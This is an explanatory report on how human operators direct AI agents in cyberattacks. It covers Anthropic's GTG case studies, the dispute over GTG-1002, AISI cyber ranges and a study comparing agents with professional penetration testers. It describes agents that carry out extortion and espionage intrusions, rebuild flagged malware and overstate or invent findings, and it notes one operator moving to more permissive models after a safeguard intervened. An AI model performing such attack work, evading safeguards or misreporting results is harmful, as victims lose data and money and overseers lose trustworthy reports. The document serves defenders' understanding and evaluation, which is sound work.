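# AI agents with human operators in cyberattacks: what changes for defenders

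## Intrusions, threat models and automation before AI agents

A network intrusion is entry into computers without their owner's permission, usually to steal data or extort money. For decades attackers did this by hand or with programs that ran on their own. Since 2025 some have used AI agents. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with software tools, where it plans a step, takes it, reads the result and plans again. The operator is the person who directs such an attack from a distance, giving the agent its goals and approvals. In an early case from September 2025, which the American non-profit MITRE catalogues as the *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, operators used agents to target about 30 organisations. How much this changes for defenders depends on what they relied on before, most of which predates language models.

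### The stages of an intrusion

*Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (about 2011), by Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin of the defence contractor Lockheed Martin, gives the best-known account of how an intrusion unfolds. It takes the term "kill chain" from American military doctrine and divides an intrusion into seven steps, which the attacker has to complete in order. *Common cyber attacks* (2016), a white paper from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), uses four. MITRE lists 15 goals that an attacker may pursue. The lists differ mainly in how much detail they use, and five stages cover most of what they have in common.

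The attacker first chooses a target and learns about it, largely from public material such as staff profiles or the software versions shown by internet-facing machines. Defenders see little of this, but they can publish less and configure machines to disclose less, roughly as the NCSC advises.

Next the attacker needs a way in, such as a vulnerability (a weakness in the system, often a software flaw), a guessable password, or an employee who opens a malicious attachment. Defenders install patches (the vendor's fixes), filter mail and train staff, though the NCSC warns against relying on the training. Patching does not help against a zero-day, a flaw the vendor does not yet know about.

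The first foothold is often of limited use, because an ordinary employee's account can access little. So the attacker looks for higher privileges, ideally an administrator's, and for credentials, such as passwords and keys, that work on other machines. The standard defence is to give each account only the rights its user's job requires.

With better credentials, the attacker spreads from machine to machine, a stage called lateral movement. The outcome depends largely on how fast each side acts. Breakout time is the interval between the first foothold and the first move to another system. Dwell time is how long the attacker stays inside before anyone notices. Defenders watch the network for unusual activity, and when they find it, they try to keep the intrusion from going further, for example by isolating a machine or revoking a credential. This is called containment.

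Finally, the attacker copies data out (exfiltration), encrypts it or destroys it. By then defenders can rely only on logs, backups and any response plan they have rehearsed. Catching an intruder late is expensive. The NCSC describes a British case in which attackers infected over 300 computers before network monitoring detected them, and the company had to return the machines to a known good state at great cost.

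Hutchins and colleagues concluded from the chain that attackers have no built-in advantage, because they must succeed at every step and the defender needs to block only one. Their evidence was a series of three malicious emails that reached Lockheed Martin in March 2009. The third exploited a flaw that neither the vendor nor the defenders knew of, and Microsoft did not patch it until May. The defenders still stopped it, because the sender had reused an internet address and a backdoor program from the earlier attempts. This is one team's account of one adversary, and the defence depended on that reuse. Hutchins and colleagues argued that attackers have to reuse tools and infrastructure to keep intrusions economical.

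### Threat models and four assumptions about attackers

That argument about reuse depends on an assumption about attackers' resources. A threat model is a set of such assumptions about who may attack, with what means, at what pace and for what gain. NIST, the American standards agency, defines threat modelling as a form of risk assessment that covers both the attack and the defence of a system. Some threat models state their assumptions explicitly. The IETF, which sets internet standards, published a threat model for OAuth, a protocol for granting access to online accounts. It includes a list headed "Attack Assumptions", and one of these is that the attacker has unlimited resources.

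A protocol designer can be that pessimistic. A hospital or a parts supplier also has a threat model, even if it is only implicit in how it spends its security budget, but it can't be as pessimistic. Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research explained why in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, written when the internet had about two billion users. In the traditional model, a single attacker faces a single defender and keeps trying until something works, so the defender must block every possible attack. Herley pointed out that two billion users can't each face an attacker like that, because they would outnumber even two million attackers a thousand to one.

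The first assumption in ordinary defence is that skilled attackers are scarce. The NCSC's white paper separates commodity tools, which anyone can download, from bespoke ones, which take specialist knowledge to make. Basic controls should defeat most attacks that use commodity tools, but organisations "have to assume" that an attacker with bespoke tools will get in. Basic controls are therefore enough for most organisations only as long as few attackers can do bespoke work. That assumption was already becoming less safe before AI agents arrived. Criminals had adopted tools made for penetration testing (breaking into a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses), and Microsoft (2022) described a criminal economy in which specialists rent or sell their tools to people who could not have built them.

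Defenders also assume that a skilled intruder works at human pace, because a person has to read the output of each command, think about it and type the next one. Hutchins and colleagues noted that the malware of espionage groups typically needs this kind of manual interaction, and their defensive strategy depends on defenders adapting faster than the intruder. A security team that takes an hour to investigate an alert assumes that the intruder will not finish within that hour.

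The third assumption is that conduct helps to identify the attacker. Analysts call a group's habits, tools and techniques its tradecraft. They use it to recognise an attacker's later attempts, as in the Lockheed Martin case, where the defenders blocked the third email without knowing who had sent it. They also use it for attribution, which means judging who was behind an attack and with what confidence. Hutchins and colleagues cared mostly about recognition and treated attribution as a possible by-product. Both uses remain central to the industry. The security company CrowdStrike (2026), for example, tracks more than 290 named adversaries.

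Fourth, low-value systems are rarely worth a skilled attacker's time. Herley put this as an inequality. An attacker who wants money needs

E{G} − C > 0

where E{G} is the average gain per attack, counting the failures, and C is the average cost, which includes the cost of finding suitable victims and of turning access into money. What matters then is how total cost grows with N, the number of targets. In a scalable attack, such as bulk phishing email or a worm, doubling the targets adds very little, so C(2N) is far below 2·C(N). Anything that takes effort per target is non-scalable, and its cost rises in proportion to N.

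An attacker who works target by target also has trouble picking out profitable victims, because they look much like everyone else. Suppose one target in 10,000 would be profitable, and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to succeed. The attacker must then find a visible trait that is about 500 times more common among the profitable targets than among the others (1/20 divided by 1/10,000). Few traits separate the two groups that well, so most people who would be profitable to attack never face a serious attack. Herley's earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), concluded that targeted attackers have to concentrate on victims whose value is both well above average and easy to see.

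This protects small and unremarkable organisations from tailored attacks, but not from scalable ones, which the NCSC tells every organisation with an internet connection to expect. It also depends on the other assumptions, since a large part of C in a tailored attack is the time of skilled people. If C were zero, Herley's inequality would constrain no attacker, and every user would be back in the traditional model, unable to neglect any defence. Herley did not expect this, partly because breaking in is only some of the work. Banks reverse fraudulent transfers, for example, so a thief with a stolen password still has to recruit someone to move the money.

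### Slammer and the limits of early automation

Cyberattacks already spread at machine speed before AI agents. On 25 January 2003, shortly before 05:30 UTC, the Slammer worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to the next) began to spread among machines running Microsoft's database software. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, measured its growth from traffic that reached monitored and unused parts of the internet. In the first minute, the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds. Code Red, a worm of 2001, had taken about 37 minutes to double. If sustained, Slammer's initial rate would turn one infected machine into 75,000 in under two and a half minutes, while Code Red's would take about ten hours.

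Slammer's own traffic clogged the networks and slowed its spread, but it still reached more than 90% of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 in all. It carried no destructive payload, but the congestion led to cancelled flights and cash-machine failures. Network administrators reacted quickly, and many sites were filtering the worm's traffic within an hour. This relieved the congestion but did not limit the spread, because almost every susceptible machine was already infected. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) concluded in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that defences against such programs would have to be automatic.

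Slammer broke some of the four assumptions for reasons other than its speed. It infected machines regardless of their value. Investigators had almost no leads because nobody claimed responsibility, nobody found the first infected machine, and much of the code came from an exploit that someone else had published. Moore and colleagues judged the worm's author to be a decent but unremarkable programmer.

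Defenders did not have to rethink everything, however, because the worm had only one method of attack. It exploited a single flaw, for which Microsoft had released a patch about six months earlier, and it failed on patched machines. It kept sending the same data to random addresses, including those of immune machines. The traffic was also unusually easy to filter, since it used a channel that most sites could close without much loss.

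Later worms did far more damage within the same limits. NotPetya caused over $10 billion in losses in 2017, according to a figure cited in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026). It exploited the same vulnerability as WannaCry, which had struck earlier that year, and a patch had been available for months before either appeared. Some worms carried several exploits, but as Guan and colleagues point out, the worm's author chose them in advance, so defenders could stop the spread by patching every vulnerability they targeted. In 2016 the American defence research agency DARPA held its Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest for systems that find and exploit software flaws without human help. Most security automation remained simpler. *LLM agents security duality*, a survey of the field by Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), describes it as running predefined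 workflows that adapted only when a person rewrote the rules.

### People at keyboards, and what an agent adds

Manual intrusions, unlike automated ones, are slow and scale badly, but they are hard to detect because they follow no fixed pattern, and hard to stop because a person who meets an obstacle tries something else. Microsoft's *Human-operated ransomware attacks* (2020) distinguishes these attacks from WannaCry and NotPetya because the people behind them study the network they have entered and adapt to what they find. The security company Sophos, looking back on the ransomware of 2018, called the turn to manual control that year's most eye-catching innovation and thought it looked like the opposite of automation.

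For about twenty years, defenders benefited from a trade-off that attackers faced. An attack could either hit many targets quickly or adapt to its target, and adapting took skilled people's time.

An agent weakens the trade-off because its next step depends on what it has just found. When one approach fails, it can use that failure to choose another that nobody scripted in advance. Guan and colleagues tested this by building a worm around an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run without the developer seeing how it is used. They released the worm in a sealed network of 33 machines seeded with common weaknesses. Over seven days with no human direction, it gained elevated access to 23.1 machines on average and copied itself to 20.4. No single patch would have stopped the worm, because it did not depend on any one flaw.

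This worm was also very slow by the standard of 2003. Slammer took ten minutes to reach 90% of its victims across the internet, while this worm had a week to spread through 33 machines. Reasoning takes time and can go wrong. Guan and colleagues note that small models often retry an exploit that has already failed, as Slammer did. An agent is better compared with a human operator, who is slower than any worm and whose hours cost much more.

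Industry statistics have only begun to reflect this mixture. CrowdStrike's yearly count of intrusions covered only interactive, hands-on-keyboard ones until 2026, when the company added automated attacks. The 2026 edition reported a rise of about 4%, against 27% the year before. The change in scope makes the two figures less comparable, as THE Journal's *Cloud Crime on the Rise as Attackers Exploit Trust* (2026) cautions, so the lower one is weak evidence that intrusions have levelled off.

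## How work is divided between the operator and the agent

People and AI agents have divided the work of intrusions in three main ways. In some cases, the model gives advice and a person carries it out. In others, the agent carries out the attack but waits for a person's approval at key steps. In still others, the person sets a goal and leaves the agent to pursue it.

Most of the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Its investigators look for attackers who misuse those models, ban their accounts and publish some of the cases under labels that begin with GTG, for "Generative Threat Group". Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a similar range, from attackers who used Claude in conversation to operations that ran for hours or days with minimal supervision. Some cases fall between two arrangements, and an attacker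 can use more than one at once.

### The model advises and the person acts

In the oldest arrangement, the attacker asks a chatbot questions and uses the answers in the attack by hand. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, recalled in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that in March 2025 attackers were still copying and pasting from chatbot conversations to try to build malware or phishing lures. The attacker has to know what to ask, notice when an answer is wrong, and run everything, so the attack goes no faster than the attacker can work.

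Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a Chinese group that used Claude for nine months as a technical adviser, programmer and analyst in a campaign against critical infrastructure in Vietnam. The group used the model for 12 of the 14 attacker goals that MITRE then listed, and it appears to have compromised major telecommunications providers, government databases and agricultural management systems. The group was already familiar with several operating systems, web applications and databases. It is hard to say how much of this the group would have achieved without the model.

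In the same report's main case, GTG-2002, the agent was already doing more than giving advice. A criminal used Claude Code, a version of Claude that can write programs and run commands, in a series of data thefts that may have affected at least 17 organisations within a month. The victims included healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The criminal threatened to publish the data the agent had copied, rather than encrypting the victims' files as ransomware groups usually do. The ransom notes demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, though Anthropic also mentions occasional higher demands.

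Anthropic describes the model in this case as "both a technical consultant and active operator". It gave the criminal guidance during live intrusions, and it also scanned networks, extracted credentials and copied data itself. The criminal set the aims, provided a file of standing instructions and decided to move on to another victim. The model made many of the decisions one might expect a person to keep, including which data to take and, based on the victims' financial records, how much to demand.

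Anthropic's accounts of how closely the criminal directed the extortion case don't quite match. In August 2025 the company wrote that the model had made "both tactical and strategic decisions". Three months later, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) contrasted the case with a newer one and described the humans in the extortion case as "very much in the loop directing operations". Both descriptions could be true if the criminal sat through every session, stepped in often and left the details to the model. But Anthropic has not published how often the criminal stepped in, and how autonomous the case sounds seems to depend on what it is compared with. The case probably belongs between advice and approval.

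### The agent acts and the person approves key steps

The newer case was GTG-1002, the September 2025 campaign against about 30 organisations, which Anthropic attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions.

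Before the first attack, people built a software framework that split each intrusion into small tasks, handed these to several instances of Claude and kept track of the results. An operator then entered a target, and the agents surveyed the target's systems, looked for vulnerabilities, wrote code to exploit them, collected credentials, searched databases and sorted what they found by its value as intelligence. They also documented everything as they went, so that one operator could take over from another. Anthropic has some evidence that the group passed its access to other teams after the first stage.

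The agents did not go straight through from start to finish. The framework had decision points, moments at which the agent's work waits for the operator's choice or approval. A shorter summary that Anthropic published with the full report puts their number at "perhaps 4-6" per campaign. The full report describes what the operators decided at them:

- which organisation to attack
- whether to go from surveying a target to exploiting a weakness in it
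- whether to use stolen credentials to reach other machines, especially sensitive ones
- which data to take out and keep.

Anthropic gives two examples of how the time was divided. In one, the agent spent one to four hours finding a vulnerability, then developing and using an exploit, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In the other, the agent worked inside a victim's database for two to six hours, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes reading the results and approving what to remove.

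Those minutes make the operator's job look easier than it was. The agent frequently overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check every result before relying on it. The two examples list only reviewing and approving. The checking probably took longer, because a person can't tell whether a password works by reading a summary. *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, an analysis by Irregular, a company that simulates attacks with AI developers, notes that this checking slowed the campaign.

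In Klein's account to CyberScoop, people were also involved at every stage. For example, after the agent listed the assets it had found at a target, a person reviewed the list before the agent began testing them. Klein said this human involvement was why Anthropic had not called the operation fully automatic, though he estimated that the same work would have taken a team of about ten without the agent. The usage logs are further evidence that the agent needed people. The group worked mostly from nine to six and took weekends off, which it would have had no reason to do if the agent could work alone.

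### The person sets a goal and leaves

By September 2026 Anthropic was describing operators who did much less during an attack. Its longest case is GTG-20006, a group whose conduct it considers consistent with Russian state espionage. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly ministries, embassies, defence bodies and defence companies in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It exported mailboxes in bulk from at least two makers of drone components and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

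Anthropic found that the group used agents in every part of this operation. The agents researched targets, set up phishing infrastructure, sent the emails, watched for victims who fell for them and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When a security product flagged the group's malware, agents modified and rebuilt it without being told to. In the phishing work, the human operator intervened mainly to revise the agents' instructions.

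Anthropic places GTG-20006 in the middle of its scale because a person made each targeting decision and directed the agents as they moved through victims' networks. Scheduled jobs did more routine work without human involvement, renewing stolen access and collecting files from victims' cloud storage. The operators of GTG-20006 still chose the targets, but much of their remaining work was closer to maintaining an automated system than to approving steps within an intrusion, as the operators of GTG-1002 had done.

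Better examples of operators letting an agent work alone come from criminals. Anthropic found several clusters of users it suspects are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and threatening to leak it. These operators gave an agent a general goal, such as retrieving data from a broad set of targets, and let it examine each network, write the programs it needed and continue until it finished. Very often the operator did not understand the victim's systems and left the specifics to the agent. In one breach of a software provider, the attackers extracted access tokens belonging to more than 40 of its corporate customers, and Anthropic reports that agents did nearly all of the work.

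Another criminal, the Russian-speaking GTG-50020, divided the work in two ways. For some targets, the operator wrote down what was in scope, sent the agents in, and had each finding retested before it went into a report. Meanwhile, other agents attacked web applications without supervision and left any credentials they collected for the operator to retrieve.

GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking espionage group, divided the work differently. Thirteen of its agents gathered documents from websites on a schedule, and others searched security products for unknown flaws while the operators were away. The operators mainly developed these systems, read the output and carried out intrusions. The automated work covered organisations in many countries, but Anthropic saw hands-on work only against victims in China. The agents found more openings than the operators followed up, and it isn't clear whether the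 operators lacked time or interest.

All of these cases come from a company looking at the use of its own models. *Inside ARTEX*, published by the security company Check Point in November 2026, shows the operators' side. It examines an agentic offensive framework that criminals had adopted. Such frameworks are ready-made software that lets a language model carry out the stages of an intrusion, and they are usually written for authorised security testing. Check Point's researchers found ten installations that their owners had misconfigured, leaving the full databases, including the operators' instructions to their agents, open to anyone on the internet.

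In many of the cases in *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (Gibson, 2026), the operator set an objective and then did little except check on progress, ask whether the agents had compromised a target yet, or occasionally change the priorities. In one campaign to steal cryptocurrency, the agents worked through 292 objectives with no further prompting, producing 230 findings and 400,791 messages, or nearly 1,400 messages per objective.

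The campaign earned $0. The agents found serious vulnerabilities, but they sometimes took a successful response from a cryptocurrency service's software as proof that they had stolen something. The message count therefore measures how active the agents were, not how much they earned. The sample is also small and unusual. Check Point counted 2,557 systems that hosted or had hosted the framework, but it could read only ten, whose operators had failed to secure their own consoles. More careful operators may supervise their agents more closely and may also make money.

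### Why people stay involved

Anthropic concludes from its 2026 cases that people have kept "the decisions that matter most to them", and names choosing targets, making money from the findings and reviewing results. People keep these for different reasons, some of which look more likely to last than others.

The choice of target depends on what the operator wants, which the agent has to be told. A state espionage group has particular ministries and companies in mind, and the operators of GTG-1002 entered theirs one at a time. Criminals can be less specific. The extortionist of 2025 went after organisations that turned up in scans of the internet, and the operators in Check Point's consoles mostly pursued kinds of business, such as gambling sites and payment services. They chose their targets once, in general terms, and left the agent to pick the specific organisations.

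Judging what stolen data is worth is similar. Agents can clearly do some of it, since they sorted the GTG-1002 material by intelligence value and priced the ransoms in the extortion case. The GTG-1002 operators still made the final decision on what to take. They presumably knew things about their customers' interests that they had left out of the instructions.

The need to check results is the best-supported reason for keeping people involved, and perhaps the one that will weaken soonest. In the GTG-1002 campaign, people caught false results, while in the cryptocurrency campaign, agents carried on with nobody correcting them. But software can do some of the checking, such as testing whether a password works or whether money has arrived in an account. GTG-50029, a lone French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties and media organisations, already used agents to vet findings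 from different AI models. Judging whether a stolen document is new or important to the person who ordered the theft would be much harder to automate.

Risk may explain which steps need the operator's approval. In GTG-1002, the agents paused before exploiting a weakness, before using stolen credentials on other machines and before removing data. Each of these steps makes an attack easier to notice or harder to undo. Anthropic does not report the operators' reasons, so this is a guess, but it fits the other cases. An espionage group that hopes to stay in a network for months can lose more through one clumsy step than a criminal who has hundreds of other possible victims. The two other espionage groups also used unattended agents for work that was fairly safe for them. GTG-20006 automated the upkeep of access it already had, and GTG-10007's scheduled agents gathered publicly accessible material.

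The attacker then has to make money from the attack, which usually depends on other people. The ShinyHunters affiliates needed victims who would give in to a threat, or buyers for data and access, much as Herley's password thief needed someone to move the money. Cryptocurrency seems to be an exception, because an agent could in principle transfer it directly to the attacker, but the operators in the exposed consoles tried this without success.

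More autonomy for an agent does not necessarily mean more harm to a victim, and Anthropic treats the two as separate. It reports that a person directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious compromises in its 2026 cases. Letting agents work alone mostly allows an attacker to cover more targets with less labour.

### The dispute over GTG-1002

Security researchers were quite suspicious of the GTG-1002 report and complained mainly that they could not check it. Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as the attackers' tools and the addresses of their machines. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, explains that investigators normally publish these traces, which other organisations can search for in their own networks to find out whether they were victims too.

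Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, wrote on LinkedIn that Anthropic's report contained nothing defenders could act on, and that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and had existing detections. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a consultant who summed up the report as "90% Flex 10% Value". Jen Easterly, a former director of the American cybersecurity agency CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign but said outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had really accelerated, how often people had to intervene, or how reliable the output was.

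Klein replied in CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others with which it has information-sharing agreements. This helps those organisations but not other companies, and the public account remains as hard to verify as before.

Others doubted that the model could have done what Anthropic described. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group, who refused to believe that attackers could get models to "jump through hoops that nobody else can". Murray raised a milder doubt, that Claude Code seemed to have worked more reliably for the attackers than it usually did. Later evidence weakens this objection. In the consoles that Check Point examined a year later, agents found and exploited serious vulnerabilities with little direction.

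The best-known figure in Anthropic's report, 80–90% for the agent's share of the work, is harder to defend because it has no clear denominator. The full report applies it to "tactical operations" and to "all tactical work", but gives people's share as 10–20% of "total effort". In Anthropic's summary, the AI performed 80–90% of "the campaign". These totals differ because tactical work, on any ordinary reading, excludes choosing the targets and building the framework. Klein called the framework the hardest part of the whole system and the one that was "human intensive".

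Counting the work of building the framework could change the agent's share a lot. Suppose, for illustration, that building it took as much work as attacking ten targets, all done by humans, and that the agent did 85% of the tactical work on each of 30 targets. The agent's share of the total work would be 0.85 × 30 out of 40, or about 64%. If the group attacked 300 targets with the same framework, the share would rise to about 82%, even though the agent had not changed.

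The human share also depends on what is counted. Anthropic bases its estimate on the operation's tempo, the volume of requests and patterns of activity, but doesn't explain how it turned these into a percentage. Counting requests would make the human share tiny, because the agent made several a second at its peak. (The summary originally said thousands a second, which Anthropic corrected the next day.) In the two worked examples, the operator's time is between 1% and 14% of the combined total, which only partly overlaps with Anthropic's 10–20%. The safest reading is that the agent carried out most of the hands-on steps once people had set everything up.

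SC Media questioned how the agent could have done such a high share of the work when people had to validate its results. It also calculated that a "handful" of successes among 30 targets means a success rate of roughly 10–17%, which could reflect good defences or the agent's limits. Murray wondered whether the false results explained the low success rate. Anthropic has not published anything about the campaign that settles this.

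Some corroboration has appeared since, though not all of it is independent. MITRE's entry on the campaign lists about two dozen techniques but cites the same source for all of them. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that the operating model of GTG-1002 had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, but this is also Anthropic's own account.

The stronger evidence comes from Mexico. According to IT Voice's *AI Attacks Are No Longer Experimental*, researchers at Gambit found that a single operator had compromised nine Mexican government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, reaching tax records, civil registry data and patient files. The researchers worked from materials recovered from attacker-controlled servers. IT Brief New Zealand adds that the operator used two commercial AI tools over 34 sessions. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026)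 compares this case with GTG-1002 and finds a similar architecture in both, though only the Mexican case left a forensic record. A person and an agent can evidently work together in this way, but the Mexican evidence can't confirm the proportions of work that Anthropic gave for GTG-1002.

Anthropic also discloses more than it used to. Its September 2026 report gives indicators of compromise for several cases, including GTG-20006. Microsoft had already described one of that group's methods in July, attacking hotel guests through the hotel's Wi-Fi, so Anthropic is not the only source for at least that part of the account.

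### What providers and vendors can see

A provider such as Anthropic can read what people asked its models to do and what the models did, but little else. Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only the use of Claude. This can skew estimates of the division of labour in either direction. If an operator types commands by hand, phones a victim or attends a meeting where somebody picks the next target, the provider's logs don't show it, and the agent's share looks larger than it was. If the operator also uses another company's model, the provider misses some of the AI's work.

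Attackers can deliberately split an operation across several providers. Irregular notes that each provider would then see only a fragment, which might look like ordinary security work. Judging by the exposed consoles, a single provider could miss a lot. Only three of the ten had American models configured, and models from the Chinese company DeepSeek appeared most often. Gibson reports that in one case the safeguards of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 intervened and the operator switched to more permissive Chinese models. Anthropic could have recorded the intervention as an attack it had stopped.

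Vendors like Check Point depend on a different kind of luck, because they can read a console only if its owner has left it open. Both also have products to sell. TechRadar reports that some researchers saw the GTG-1002 disclosure as marketing meant to exaggerate what AI can do, although a company that announces that spies have used its product also reveals a weakness in it.

Neither kind of source can show how common each arrangement is. Anthropic states that its 2026 cases are the most notable and novel it found rather than typical misuse, so they probably involve more autonomy than most. An attacker who asks a chatbot a few questions and then works by hand leaves little material for a case study. Victims' logs don't settle the question either, because they record what happened on a machine but not whether a person or an agent decided on it. An investigator also needs evidence from the attacker's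 side to determine who decided, such as the evidence from Gibson's ten consoles and the servers in the Mexican case.

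## What controlled tests show about agents with and without people

In a controlled test, unlike in a real intrusion, researchers decide beforehand how much human help an agent will get and can check its results afterwards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has tested agents without human help. It builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and gives a model access and a goal.

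### AISI's simulated networks

One of these ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a small, weakly defended company. A full attack takes 32 steps, from surveying the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. No model finished it until April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, the units of text used to measure model use. Mythos Preview was still making progress near that limit, so AISI expected it to do better with a larger budget.

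The same model failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so this is weak evidence about how well it can attack industrial equipment. A month later AISI tested a newer version, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to results quoted in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). With only ten attempts each time, the rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones could be chance. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of progress, because no model had completed that range before.

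On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from its hardest range so far, Zero Energy, which represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its security. AISI had deliberately left a weak path for models to find in the earlier ranges but not in Zero Energy, so a model had to discover its own route.

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs at the test, and the company's GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model use, while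 GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

Twelve attempts is also a small sample. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed twelve times in a row about one time in 20. But the gap between the two newer models and GPT-5.6 Sol is far too large to be luck. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

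*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes several conditions that favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that make the models refuse harmful requests. The network ran automated endpoint protection, software that looks for malicious activity on each machine, but nobody was watching it and neither a person nor an AI responded to alerts. One of Windows' built-in protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation. The machines also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

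An unintended error in the network's setup also let the models reach protected internal systems without first compromising the internet-facing machines. The result is therefore closer to a test of an attacker who already has a foothold than of one who has to break in from the internet. AISI also set a narrow goal, administrative control of the research systems, so the models did not have to find valuable data, copy it out or make money from it.

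AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that, because the safeguards were off, the result measures what the models can do rather than what a member of the public can get them to do. The result matters most for defenders who expect attackers to obtain a similarly capable model whose safeguards don't stop them.

Other differences from a real company could make Zero Energy easier or harder to attack. It is small and runs entirely on its own premises, whereas most organisations rely on cloud services for logins and security tools. It also has no real users to deceive and no forgotten old machines, both of which often help attackers.

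### Agents against professional testers

AISI's results include no direct comparison with people. The most realistic study that does, *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025), is now a year old. In it, ten professional testers and several agents looked for weaknesses in a live university network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers built one of the agents, ARTEMIS, for the purpose. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model hands tasks to other agents, and a separate component checks their findings before submitting them. The researchers ran two versions, one using only OpenAI's GPT-5 and the other a mixture of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

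The testers had up to ten hours each, and the researchers counted only the first ten hours of ARTEMIS's work. They scored every valid finding for severity and technical difficulty, deliberately rewarding difficult finds. The mixed version of ARTEMIS came second overall with 95.2 points, behind one professional with 111.4. It would also have come second on severity alone, behind a different professional. The GPT-5 version scored 53.2, ahead of five of the ten people, one by only 0.2 points.

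Existing agents did much worse. Two refused the task, and one stalled while surveying the network. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, stopped in under 20 minutes and beat only two of the professionals, even though it also ran GPT-5. The software around a model can therefore matter a great deal, and a poor result from one agent is weak evidence that its model can't do the work.

ARTEMIS was bad at using graphical interfaces, and it missed a serious flaw that eight of the ten professionals found. It tended to report a discovery and move on, while the best testers tried to use the discovery to get further. But it could follow up to eight leads at once, whereas one tester noticed a promising server and never went back to it. Both versions of ARTEMIS also compromised an older server that human testers gave up on because their browsers would not open its page.

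Lin and colleagues then gave the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS hints about four weaknesses that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed. It found each one at least once, though not at every level of hint. The researchers concluded that the agent had more trouble recognising a weakness than exploiting one. This suggests that a person who only tells an agent where to look could help it quite a lot, although the hints came from researchers who already knew what the weaknesses were.

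The study was too small for statistical tests, and a normal penetration test lasts one or two weeks. The university's IT staff also knew about the test and let through suspicious actions they would usually have blocked.

Newer models far outperform those in ARTEMIS. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests the company ran with OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is also newer than any model in ARTEMIS, solved 34. These results and the Zero Energy result make the 2025 ranking a poor guide to how agents now compare with professionals. But Irregular's figures compare models with each other, and only a new contest on a live network would show how many professionals the current models beat.

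### Success, cost and false findings

In the ARTEMIS study, the GPT-5 version of the agent cost $18 an hour and beat half the professionals. The version that beat nine of them cost $59 an hour, about the same as a professional at $60. The study's best-known cost comparison, $18 against $60, uses the GPT-5 version.

The hourly rates also don't measure how much each hour produced. The table below gives a rough cost per valid finding, assuming the agents cost the same amount each hour and every professional worked the full ten hours at $60 an hour.

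| Tester in the study by Lin and colleagues | Valid findings | Share of submissions that were valid | Cost of ten hours | Cost per valid finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 | 100% | $600 | $46 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 9 | 82% | $590 | $66 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 6 | 55% | $182 | $30 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | $600 | $200 |

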